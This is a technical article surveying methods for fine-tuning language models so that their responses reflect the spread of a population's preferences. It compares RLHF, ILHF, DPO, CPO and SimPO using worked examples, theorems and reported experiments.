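# Benjamin Van Roy and co-authors on fine-tuning language models to represent a whole population's preferences

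## Two aims for fine-tuning: the best answer or the range of answers people prefer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by drawing tokens one after another. Developers train it to predict text from the web, then fine-tune it by training it further on far less data so that its responses suit the people who will use it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and training pushes the model towards responses like the ones they chose. People disagree about which response is better, so developers have to decide whether the model should learn the one response that does best across the whole population or learn to give different responses in roughly the proportions in which people favour them.

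Benjamin Van Roy and several co-authors have argued that a fine-tuned model's responses should reflect the proportions of people's preferences. According to his Stanford University page, Van Roy has taught there since 1998, works on reinforcement learning and alignment, and founded a research team at DeepMind. He lists both Stanford and Google DeepMind as affiliations on the second of the group's two main papers, which were led by Wanqiao Xu of Stanford. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to fine-tune a model so that its responses vary as people's preferences vary. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) then showed that this method goes wrong when many responses say nearly the same thing.

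The reasons for wanting such a model come from a shorter, earlier paper, *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023). In that paper, a model is inclusive if its responses reflect the spread of preferences in the population, and fully inclusive if it gives each response with the probability that a random member of the population would choose it. An agglomerative model puts all or nearly all of its probability on the single response judged best overall.

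### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each next action, and here the actions are tokens. Most developers then train the model on example answers that people have written. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) count this training as a separate step.

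Next come the comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator chose the longer answer. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a number, its reward, as an estimate of how much people would like it. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices:

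P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The split in people's choices depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even split, and if two-thirds of people choose A, the reward of A exceeds that of B by log 2, or about 0.69. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Each response gets one reward for everybody, so the model represents disagreement only through the size of the difference between rewards.

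Policy optimisation, the last step, adjusts the language model itself to maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and τ is a positive number. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum over all responses y of P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]; it is zero when the distributions are equal and large when P puts weight on responses that Q makes rare. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit errors in the reward model.

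This procedure favours a single response, which is easiest to see without the penalty. Expected reward is a weighted average, so the policy maximises it by putting all its weight on the response with the highest reward, however small the lead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers a population split almost evenly between two responses and notes that RLHF puts all the weight on the one with slightly more support. If a few people changed their preference, the model would switch to the other response.

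The penalty softens this by pulling the fine-tuned model towards the pretrained one, but the pretrained model's spread of answers may not resemble the population's. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe the outcome as a midpoint between a model that only predicts text and one that always returns the top-scoring response.

### The case for one best answer

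If each user gets one response, the agglomerative model gives more users their favourite. Suppose two-thirds of people like response 1 best and one-third like response 2 best. A model that always gives response 1 gives two-thirds of users their favourite. A model that matches the shares does so for only 5/9 of users on average (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), because it varies its responses without information about who prefers which, and so gives response 2 to about a third of the majority. Since varying the answer gives fewer users their favourite, any benefit has to come from users who look at several responses or from some later use of the spread.

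Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue on democratic grounds that when a majority ranks one response first, the model should return it. Standard RLHF does not always do this, because it in effect implements the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for every place in a ranking. In their example, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Most people rank blue first, but red gets 7 points to blue's 6, so RLHF leans towards red. "The answer most people prefer" is therefore only a loose description of what RLHF finds, but that is a reason to repair the method and keep the aim.

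Many questions also have a correct answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers, which someone can verify or which nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, for which the evidence is inconclusive or which large parts of the population would accept. Where people agree, an inclusive model would give one answer anyway. But where many people are wrong, a model that faithfully copies the population repeats their error as often as they make it. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same worry about harmful opinions, which the model would express more often the more common they are, unless the developer first rules some responses out. They also point out that randomness is undesirable where someone needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

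Developers use preference data for only some of these questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one component of current post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Developers can use this last method for mathematics problems, which narrows the dispute to questions of taste, judgement and value.

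Even there, users can say what they want. OpenAI takes roughly this approach in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Models should be objective by default, but users and developers can customise them within limits. A single response can also present several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The pretrained version mostly took one side in each response, while the fine-tuned chat version presented both sides far more often. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, and use distributional pluralism to mean matching the share of a population that holds each view. Someone who wants advice on a disputed question would probably get more from a survey of the main positions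 than from one position drawn at random.

### The case for an inclusive model

Arumugam and colleagues begin with an amateur writer who wants an article on some topic and has preferences about style. The writer enters a short prompt, samples a few dozen drafts and keeps the best. With an agglomerative model, all the drafts are the same, so the writer has nothing to choose between.

They then answer three objections from a "devil's advocate". The first is that the writer could describe the desired style in the prompt. They agree that this is possible in principle, but argue that much of the value of these systems lies in sparing people that effort, and that spelling out everything relevant to the choice would bring it back. The second is that the model could put the whole distribution of possible articles into a single response, but they reply that this would be far too long for anyone to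 use. The third is that the writer could ask the agglomerative model for a set of independent random drafts. They grant that this prompt might work, but question how developers would choose between models that offer it. Annotators would have to judge which of two sets looks more like a fair random sample, and psychologists have found that people are bad at judging randomness even in coin flips.

Some of these replies hold up better than others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on tasks where the prompt stated a target distribution. They measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When the model gave one sample per call, the average error was at least 0.43 under every prompt they tried. When it listed many examples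 in a single call, or wrote out the probabilities, the error fell to 0.03. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, asking once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for pooling answers from simulated respondents. Asking directly for the range is therefore a better workaround than Arumugam and colleagues allowed, at least for short answers, and survey data can be used to check the range, which human judges do badly. But the error is still sizeable, and the workaround helps only users who think to ask. The results also may not carry over from survey questions with five options to a few dozen full-length articles.

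In the other case, a physician describes a patient with very unusual symptoms, unlike anything in the training data. An agglomerative model returns one diagnosis. Repeated samples from an inclusive model would give several, showing the physician that the model has little basis for a diagnosis. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more data would reduce, whereas the writer's case involves variation between people, which remains however much the model learns. Arumugam and colleagues draw this distinction, but they define a fully inclusive model only by the shares of people who would choose each response. Those shares reflect medical doubt only if the people choosing know enough medicine to disagree for good reasons.

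Perhaps a better argument is that the fine-tuned model can be a starting point for later work. Pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about how people differ, because web text varies as its writers do, and agglomerative fine-tuning destroys that knowledge. Xu and colleagues add in the 2023 paper that the loss is hard to undo, since once a model has put all its weight on one response, further gradient-based training cannot restore the others or follow a shift in what people want. On this view, a developer can later make versions of the inclusive model for particular groups or users, and the public need not use the original directly. Matching the overall shares does not by itself produce those versions, though. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) treats personalisation as a separate problem, because a model can be well calibrated to a population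 and still give a particular user an unsuitable response.

### Two ways to keep score

Arumugam and colleagues attribute the tendency towards agglomeration to how developers compare models. In each trial, two models respond to the same prompt and an annotator picks the response they prefer. A model's agglomerative score is the number of trials it wins.

The inclusive score looks instead at the probabilities that the model assigned. In each trial, take the two responses on the table, whichever model wrote them. The model under evaluation earns

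log [ p(chosen response) / (p(A's response) + p(B's response)) ]

where p is that model's own probability for each response. A model loses little when people choose what it considered likely and a great deal when they choose what it considered nearly impossible. It loses nothing merely because the annotator preferred its rival's response.

Their worked example has one prompt, two possible responses, and a population in which two-thirds prefer response 1. Model A is inclusive and gives response 1 with probability 2/3 and response 2 with probability 1/3, while Model B always gives response 1.

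| Trial | A's response | B's response | Annotator picks | Added to A's inclusive score | Added to B's inclusive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B's (a coin toss) | log(1/2) | log(1/2) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B's | log(2/3) | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A's | log(1/3) | −∞ |

B wins two of the three trials and so wins the agglomerative contest. On the inclusive score, A totals log(1/9), about −2.20, while B totals minus infinity because the annotator in the third trial chose a response to which B had given zero probability. Arumugam and colleagues print a different total for A, 2 log(2/3) + log(1/3), or about −1.91. That figure overlooks the fact that both models gave the same response in the first trial, in which case the formula yields log(1/2) for any model. A scores higher than B with either total.

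In this example, three trials are too few to favor A, the model with the right probabilities. A model with probabilities of one-half each would have scored log(1/8) on the same responses, slightly better than A, because the two informative trials split evenly. Over many trials, A would come out ahead. When the two responses differ, A's expected score is about −0.64 per trial, compared with −0.69 for the even-handed model and about −0.84 for a model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

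### What the theorems prove

Four theorems generalize the example. Theorem 2 shows that for any model there is a deterministic one, with a fixed response to each prompt, that does at least as well against it in expected agglomerative score. If every fixed response lost to the model's random responses more than half the time, a second copy of the model would too, because its responses are a mixture of those fixed ones. That is impossible, since a copy must break even with the original.

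The authors introduce the theorem by describing a single deterministic model that matches any other, which is more than they prove. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a case where no such model exists. Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob green over red over blue, and Carla blue over green over red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so every fixed answer loses to another.

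Theorem 3 is the counterpart for the inclusive score. In expectation, the fully inclusive model scores at least as well as any rival it faces. The theorem assumes that choices follow a multinomial logit model, in which each person's liking for a response is a value common to everyone plus a personal random term, drawn independently for each response from a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Each response's share of choices is then proportional to the exponential of its common value. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Van Roy and his co-authors later criticized this assumption.

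Theorems 4 and 5 concern someone who uses the model as a stand-in for an opinion poll. This decision-maker samples T responses to one prompt and takes the action that would have been best on average for those responses. The value of each action lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what a random person favours. By Theorem 4, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen action falls short of the best one by no more than

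2√KL + √[(2/T) log(2 × number of actions / δ)]

where KL is the divergence of the model's response distribution from the fully inclusive one. For a fully inclusive model the first term vanishes and only sampling error remains. With ten actions, a thousand samples and δ of 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 0.11.

Theorem 5 gives a case where an agglomerative model does much worse. Half the population favours response 1 and half favours response 2. A safe action is worth 2/3 if the person favours response 1 and 1 if they favour response 2, while a risky action is worth 1 and 0 respectively. The safe action therefore averages 5/6 and the risky one 1/2. A model that always gives response 1 ties with the inclusive model on the agglomerative score. But a decision-maker who samples from it sees only response 1, however many samples they draw, so they take the risky action and lose an average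 of 1/3 compared with the safe one. By the authors' formula, other values bring the loss close to 1/2. The authors built the example to make their point, and it shows that such losses can happen but not how often.

### Whose shares, and from what data

Matching a population's preferences requires specifying the population. Arumugam and colleagues assume that annotators are drawn at random from humanity, which settles the question in theory. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT and find no obvious answer. They add that nobody has data on how often people would give each response to many open-ended prompts. A model can also match the population as a whole while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model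 that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right.

Pairwise comparisons also do not fully determine the shares of first choices. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise contest is a tie and nobody puts B first. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every contest is still a tie, but nobody puts A first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise preferences can always reproduce these shares, and they instead estimate the range of shares that the data allow. Theorem 3 avoids the problem by assuming the logit model, under which pairwise choices do determine the shares. In both cases above, it would give each response a share of one-third.

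## The language model as its own reward function

The inclusive score can rank finished models, but developers also need a way to train models that score well. In May 2023 Xu and colleagues proposed Inclusive Learning from Human Feedback (ILHF), which fine-tunes a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model or a policy optimisation stage. ILHF uses the log-probabilities the model already computes as the rewards.

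### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. An agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. The policy is part of the agent, while the reward function and the rule for moving between states are part of the environment. This division is the agent-environment interface of the paper's title. When a robot learns to walk, for instance, its next position depends on physics, and its reward comes from a formula that engineers wrote.

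Writing a response fits the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. An episode starts with a new prompt and ends when the response is complete or reaches a maximum length. The language model is the policy, as in RLHF. It is also a simulator, because it can generate whole episodes by using its own output as input. Any language model can do this, and appending a token is trivial, so the reward is the interesting part of the proposal.

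Xu and colleagues set the reward for choosing token a in state s to log π(a|s). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the rewards along the way add up to the log-probability of the response:

total reward of y = log π(y|x)

where x is the prompt. A response with probability 1/10 earns about −2.3, and one with probability 1/100 about −4.6. In the usual arrangement, changing the policy leaves the reward function alone. Here every update to the model's parameters changes both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had derived rewards from policies, and present the merging of two stages of RLHF as the new step.

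The definition looks circular, since the response that the model already finds likeliest earns the most. A policy that simply maximised this reward would always give that response. Xu and colleagues pass over this when they describe the pretrained model as the policy that maximises its own reward. Their description is correct only if the objective also includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For any policy q, expected reward plus entropy is then

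Σ q(y) [log π(y) − log q(y)] = −KL(q ‖ π)

which is highest when q equals π. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which appeared five months later, uses the same link. With an entropy bonus, the policy's log-probability can replace the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Developers can then learn a policy from preferences by supervised learning.

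The circularity does no harm because ILHF never carries out the maximisation. The prompts and human labels still come from outside the model, and the labels provide all the new information. The pretrained model's log-probabilities are a first guess at the rewards. They are wrong to the extent that web text differs from what people want, and the labels correct them. Since people remain part of the environment, "shattering" is a strong word for this scheme.

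### The loss and why its optimum is inclusive

In each comparison, the current model generates two independent responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks one. The softmax function turns the two log-probabilities into a predicted choice by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum:

Q(A) = π(A) / [π(A) + π(B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log π as the reward. The loss is the KL divergence from the person's label to this prediction. Since the label puts all its weight on the chosen response, only one term remains:

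loss = −log [ π(chosen) / (π(A) + π(B)) ]

This loss is the negative of Arumugam and colleagues' inclusive score, so lowering the loss raises the score. The score applies to responses from two competing models, whereas in training both responses come from the model being trained.

Using log-probabilities as rewards does not restrict which preferences the Bradley-Terry model can express. The model depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. One choice of constant makes the exponentials of the rewards sum to one over all responses, so that they form a probability distribution. RLHF fits the rewards and then looks for responses that score highly, while ILHF fits them in this normalised form and keeps the distribution.

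To see where training leads, take two responses y and y′, and let s be the share of people who choose y over y′. The expected loss on this pair is

−s log Q(y) − (1 − s) log [1 − Q(y)]

which is lowest when Q(y) = s. At that point π(y)/π(y′) = s/(1 − s), so the model's odds match the population's. Under the multinomial logit assumption these are also the odds P(y)/P(y′), where P(y) is the share of people who would choose y from among all possible responses. If the model matches the odds for every pair, then for any fixed y′

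1/π(y′) = Σ π(y)/π(y′) = Σ P(y)/P(y′) = 1/P(y′)

where the sums run over all responses y. So π and P are the same distribution.

People do not have to compare every pair of responses. If the odds are 5 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C, the only distribution that fits gives A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 per cent. But this works only if a chain of comparisons links all the responses, the model is flexible enough to fit the odds, and the odds are consistent with one another. In the earlier example of Ana, Bob and Carla, the preferences form a circle in which each colour beats the next by 2 to 1. The product of the three odds is 8, but under any probability distribution it would be 1, so no model can fit all three and training produces a compromise. Van Roy and his co-authors later showed that near-identical responses also break the logit assumption.

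### The one-token case

The paper's smallest example has one prompt and two possible responses, the single tokens −1 and 1. The pretrained model gives −1 with probability 0.77, while two-thirds of people prefer it. If p is the model's probability for −1, the expected loss on a pair of different responses is

−(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p)

This is 0.664 at the pretrained value, 1.54 at p = 0.99, and lowest at p = 2/3, where it is 0.637. Training therefore makes the majority's favourite less likely, because its pretrained probability was higher than its actual support.

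Training stops there because the average gradient is zero. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, weighted by the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At p = 2/3, two-thirds of the labels push towards −1 with weight 1/3, and one-third push away from it with weight 2/3, so the pushes cancel.

When the two responses in a comparison are identical, the predicted probability is one-half whatever p is, so the loss is fixed at log 2 and its gradient is zero. At p = 0.77, the responses are identical in about 65 per cent of comparisons, which leaves roughly 23 useful labels in a round of 64 prompts, the size used in the paper's experiments. At p = 0.99, they are identical 98 per cent of the time, which is part of the reason a model that has become nearly agglomerative recovers so slowly.

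The optimum of exactly 2/3 depends on treating the sampled pairs as fixed data, as the ILHF algorithm does. It collects a batch of labels with the current model, then computes the gradient of the loss on that batch. If the gradient also accounted for how p affects which pairs the model generates, the minimum would move to about 0.65, because identical pairs have a higher loss and a more even model generates fewer of them.

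### Why exploration still matters

Once people have labelled the responses, ILHF is ordinary supervised learning. But the model generates those responses, so it affects what it can learn. Suppose the pretrained model gives some response a probability of 1 in 1,000, although a tenth of the population would like it best. That response would appear in about one comparison in 500. Human labels are expensive, and the RLHF reward model reduces the need for them by standing in for people during policy optimisation. ILHF as proposed requires new human labels in every round, so the value of each label matters more.

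Xu and colleagues borrow a remedy from reinforcement learning called Thompson sampling. An agent that is unsure how its world works draws one hypothesis at random from those it finds plausible, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates its beliefs on the result. Options that might be good thus get a trial, and they get fewer trials as evidence against them builds up. Nobody can compute the full range of plausible hypotheses for a neural network, so the authors approximate it with a set of models, a technique known as ensemble sampling. Their version, Ensemble-ILHF, works as follows:

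1. Make several copies of the pretrained model and add small random perturbations to each copy's parameters.
2. For each prompt, pick one copy at random and use it to generate both responses.
3. Ask a person to choose between the responses, and pool the labels from all the copies.
4. Train every copy on the pooled labels with the ILHF loss, but reweight the data at random for each copy ("double or nothing", so that a comparison counts twice or not at all).
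5. Add a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards their starting values, and repeat from step 2.

The perturbations make the copies differ before there are any labels, and the penalty preserves those differences where the labels contain little information. Random reweighting also makes the copies disagree when there are few labels. With many labels, the random weights average out, the copies converge, and the method behaves like plain ILHF. In the paper's simulations, the ensemble learned faster than a single model.

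If the logit assumption holds and the model can fit the odds, this kind of exploration affects how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. The best prediction for each pair of responses is the share of the population that prefers one to the other, however often the pair comes up, so the responses can be sampled from any distribution that covers the possibilities. If no distribution can match the shares for all pairs, frequent pairs count for more, and the sampling method does affect the result.

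The computation required is a bigger doubt. The authors tested up to 50 copies, but these shared most of a tiny network and differed only in an output vector of at most ten numbers. Fifty full copies of a large model would take far more computation. The authors left larger systems and more sophisticated exploration to future work.

### Direct Preference Optimization

In the same month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed another way to do without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also turns a language model's probabilities into rewards, but it starts from the usual RLHF objective, with β in place of τ as the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective for a reward function r is

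π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the recorded choices:

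−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response the same probability, this is the ILHF loss.

The difference changes the result. With enough data, and under the logit assumption, DPO gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × P(y)^(1/β). In the one-token case, the odds in favour of −1 become (0.77/0.23) × 2^(1/β). For β = 1 that is 6.7 to 1, or 87 per cent, and for β = 0.1, a common default, it is about 3,400 to 1. As β grows very large, the probability of −1 falls back towards the reference model's 0.77. No positive β gives the population's 2/3, because the reference model already favours −1 too strongly and DPO multiplies its odds by 2^(1/β), which is always greater than 1.

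This correctly solves the problem Rafailov and colleagues set themselves, which is to maximise reward without moving too far from the reference model. They also make the familiar objection that a model that copies the population would repeat common misconceptions.

DPO generates its pairs once from the reference model, or takes them from an existing public dataset, whereas ILHF keeps generating new pairs from the model as it trains. In 2024 Xu and colleagues restated their method as inclusive learning (IL) and added a KL penalty to the loss for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has a fixed weight while the rest of the loss is a sum over the dataset, so the penalty has less influence as the number of labels grows.

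### Later methods with log-probability rewards

Other researchers have since dropped the reference model from DPO and arrived at losses close to ILHF's. The nearest comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a different group led by Haoran Xu, objected that DPO has to store and run two models. Their method, CPO, replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution, which cancels out and leaves

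−log σ( β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected) ) − log π(chosen)

With β = 1, the first term equals the ILHF loss. They used β = 0.1. At that value, the first term alone would turn a 2-to-1 split in the population into odds of 1,024 to 1. The second term trains the model to reproduce the preferred translations.

They wanted to improve translations, and especially to teach the model to avoid ones that are good but slightly flawed. For most of the data, two automatic scoring models rated three candidate translations, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses. A fixed scoring rule always ranks the same pair the same way, so these labels contain no disagreement for the model to represent. Even the pure ILHF loss would keep raising the odds of the chosen response on such data, since a model of a unanimous population should give one answer. An inclusive result requires both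 a suitable loss and labels from people who disagree.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide the log-probability by the length of the response. With |y| for the number of tokens in y, the reward is

r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y)

and the loss is −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ ), where γ is a positive margin by which the chosen response should win. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the purpose as aligning the reward in training with the likelihood that matters when the model generates text. Meng and colleagues found that DPO often fails to do this: in only about half of their training pairs did the response with the higher DPO reward also have the higher average log-probability.

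Both changes move the optimum away from the population's shares. Suppose people are evenly split between a response of 10 tokens and one of 100. Equal rewards then require equal average log-probabilities per token. If that average is −1, the short response has probability e^(−10) and the long one e^(−100), so the short one is e^90 times as likely. The margin exaggerates majorities. With β = 1, one-token responses and a population split 2 to 1, a margin of 1 raises the model's odds of giving the majority response from 2 to about 3.3.

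| Method | Reward of response y | Other terms | Odds for the majority's choice when people split 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILHF | log π(y) | none | 2 |
| DPO | β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] | none | 2^(1/β) × the reference model's odds |
| CPO | β log π(y) | likelihood of the chosen response | 2^(1/β), from the first term alone |
| SimPO | (β/L) log π(y) | margin γ | 2^(L/β) without the margin, more with it |

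*The last column assumes two responses of equal length, L tokens each.*

Meng and colleagues evaluated SimPO mainly by how often an automatic judge preferred its responses to another model's, an agglomerative score, but one of their tests bears on ILHF. When they removed the division by length, so that the reward was again the plain log-probability times a constant, the model produced long, repetitive text. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent in one setting. They explain that longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so when the chosen response is longer, training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to give it the higher reward. They kept the margin in this test and trained on a fixed dataset, so it was not a trial of ILHF. But all the responses in the 2023 experiments had the same length,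 so those experiments could not have revealed the problem.

A log-probability reward does not make a method inclusive. An example is sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a related method that Xu and colleagues group with IL in their 2024 paper. SLiC's loss on a comparison is zero once log π(chosen) exceeds log π(rejected) by a margin δ, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Without its KL penalty, the expected loss for a divided population is lowest when the majority's response leads by exactly δ, whether that majority is 51 or 99 per cent. ILHF, by contrast, reproduces the size of a majority because its logarithmic loss is lowest at the true share.

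The CPO and SimPO papers do not cite the 2023 ILHF paper, and both present their losses as modifications of DPO. Their resemblance to ILHF is therefore not evidence that ILHF influenced them.

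## Does maximising reward erase minority preferences?

Xu and colleagues tested ILHF on two artificial problems, both small enough that they knew exactly what the population preferred. The first is the one-token case, in which the pretrained model gives the response −1 with probability 0.77 and two-thirds of people prefer that response. They used REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy optimisation algorithms, as a stand-in for RLHF. It samples a response and changes that response's log-probability in proportion to its reward.

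Van Roy and his co-authors did not train a reward model. They gave REINFORCE the logarithms of the true shares as rewards, about −0.41 for the response −1 and −1.10 for the response 1, so a poor estimate of what people want could not explain a failure. ILHF received only the choices of simulated people. Both methods used 64 prompts per round, and the results were averaged over 20 random seeds.

They ran REINFORCE with several strengths of KL penalty. With a weak penalty, the model gave −1 almost every time, and with a strong one, it stayed close to its pretrained probabilities. REINFORCE did not match the population's two-thirds at any strength they tried, while ILHF did.

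### Why no penalty strength worked

The earlier calculation for DPO explains the failure, because DPO starts from the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. With the logarithms of the shares as rewards, the odds in favour of −1 are again (0.77/0.23) × 2^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and they exceed the target of 2 for every β. The outcome changes with other pretrained models:

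| Pretrained probability of −1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 93% | 87% | 78% |
| 0.67 | 89% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.40 | 73% | 57% | 42% |

In the second row, the pretrained model already matches the population, and training on a perfect reward makes the match worse. In the third, the pretrained model is indifferent between the two responses, and β = 1 gives exactly two-thirds. In the last row, the optimum equals two-thirds when β is about 0.63.

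So reinforcement learning can produce an inclusive model, and it failed in this test because of the reference model and the penalty strength. REINFORCE failed at every strength only because the pretrained model overstated the majority. This doesn't help developers much, because a real model will overstate the majority on some prompts and understate it on others, and no single penalty strength β can correct both.

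### A synthetic language

For the second problem, Xu and colleagues invented a language with the same two tokens. A small recurrent network generates the text one token at a time, keeping a two-number summary of the text so far. A weighted sum of the two numbers determines the probability that the next token is 1. One set of weights produces "ideal text", the kind people want. A randomly perturbed version of those weights produces "shadow text", which stands in for text from the web.

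The authors pretrained every model on 1,000 shadow documents. The prompts were also shadow text, so the models could learn about the ideal weights only from the labels. Prompts and responses were each 64 tokens long. A simulated person chose between two responses, picking each with probability proportional to its likelihood as ideal text.

Fine-tuning lasted 100 rounds of 64 prompts, or 6,400 comparisons. The divergence between the ideal distribution and the model's fell towards zero for ILHF and for Ensemble-ILHF, which explores with several perturbed copies of the model. It remained large for REINFORCE at every penalty strength. The same pattern appeared with responses of 128 and 256 tokens.

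Ensembles learned faster than a single model, though adding more copies brought diminishing gains. After 100 rounds, the inclusive score ratios for ensembles of 10, 15, 30 and 50 copies were 1.038, 1.047, 1.034 and 1.037, where a value above 1 means that the ensemble beats plain ILHF. Standard errors were between 0.006 and 0.009. The advantage is therefore about 3 to 5 per cent, with no sign on this measure that 50 copies are better than 10.

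Several features of the set-up favour ILHF. The simulated people were built to follow the logit assumption, and the models were flexible enough to represent the ideal distribution exactly. The inclusive score is the ILHF loss with its sign reversed, so the head-to-head contest measures what ILHF was trained to do. The divergence measure avoids that circularity, but it still scores RLHF against a target that RLHF is not designed to reach.

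REINFORCE is also noisier than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, and Van Roy and his co-authors deliberately left out the usual ways of reducing the noise. A better optimiser would reach the same penalised optimum more reliably, so for the one-token case the calculation is stronger evidence than the experiment. Neither problem involves a real language model or human judgements.

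### Preference collapse in real models

A year later, Xiao, Li and colleagues made a similar argument in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) and tested it on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards a minority's preference. If the reference model favours one response by 99 to 1 and people are evenly split, the model that maximises the penalised reward still favours that response by 99 to 1, whatever the value of β.

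Such lopsided odds were common. When the authors sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even. The authors suspect length is partly responsible, because longer responses tend to be less probable.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty. They looked for a function R such that maximising the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), its share under the logit model. Setting the derivatives to zero leads to a differential equation whose solution is

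R(π) = −log π

plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so this objective is reward plus entropy with a weight of one. It is equivalent to the uniform reference model with β = 1 in the table above. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove the reference model's influence.

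In its pure form, the method made OPT-1.3B stop producing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is token by token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far more nonsense strings than meaningful ones, so even if the reward model gives each nonsense string only a tiny share, together they can take up most of the total. The reference model biases the proportions, but it also keeps the output readable. The 2023 experiments could not have revealed this problem because every string in their synthetic language was valid text.

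Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only where the reference model's probability exceeded a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere. They measured the divergence between the fine-tuned model's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's predicted choices. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 under their method. On OPT-1.3B, the best reported improvement was from 1.16 to 0.68. These gains are sizeable, but considerable mismatch remains, and the comparison is with a reward model rather than a survey of people.

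In the Llama results, entropy, presumably averaged per token, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 as the match with the reward model improved. A model can therefore become more faithful to a set of preferences while its choice of words becomes less varied.

### Weak penalties and equal rewards

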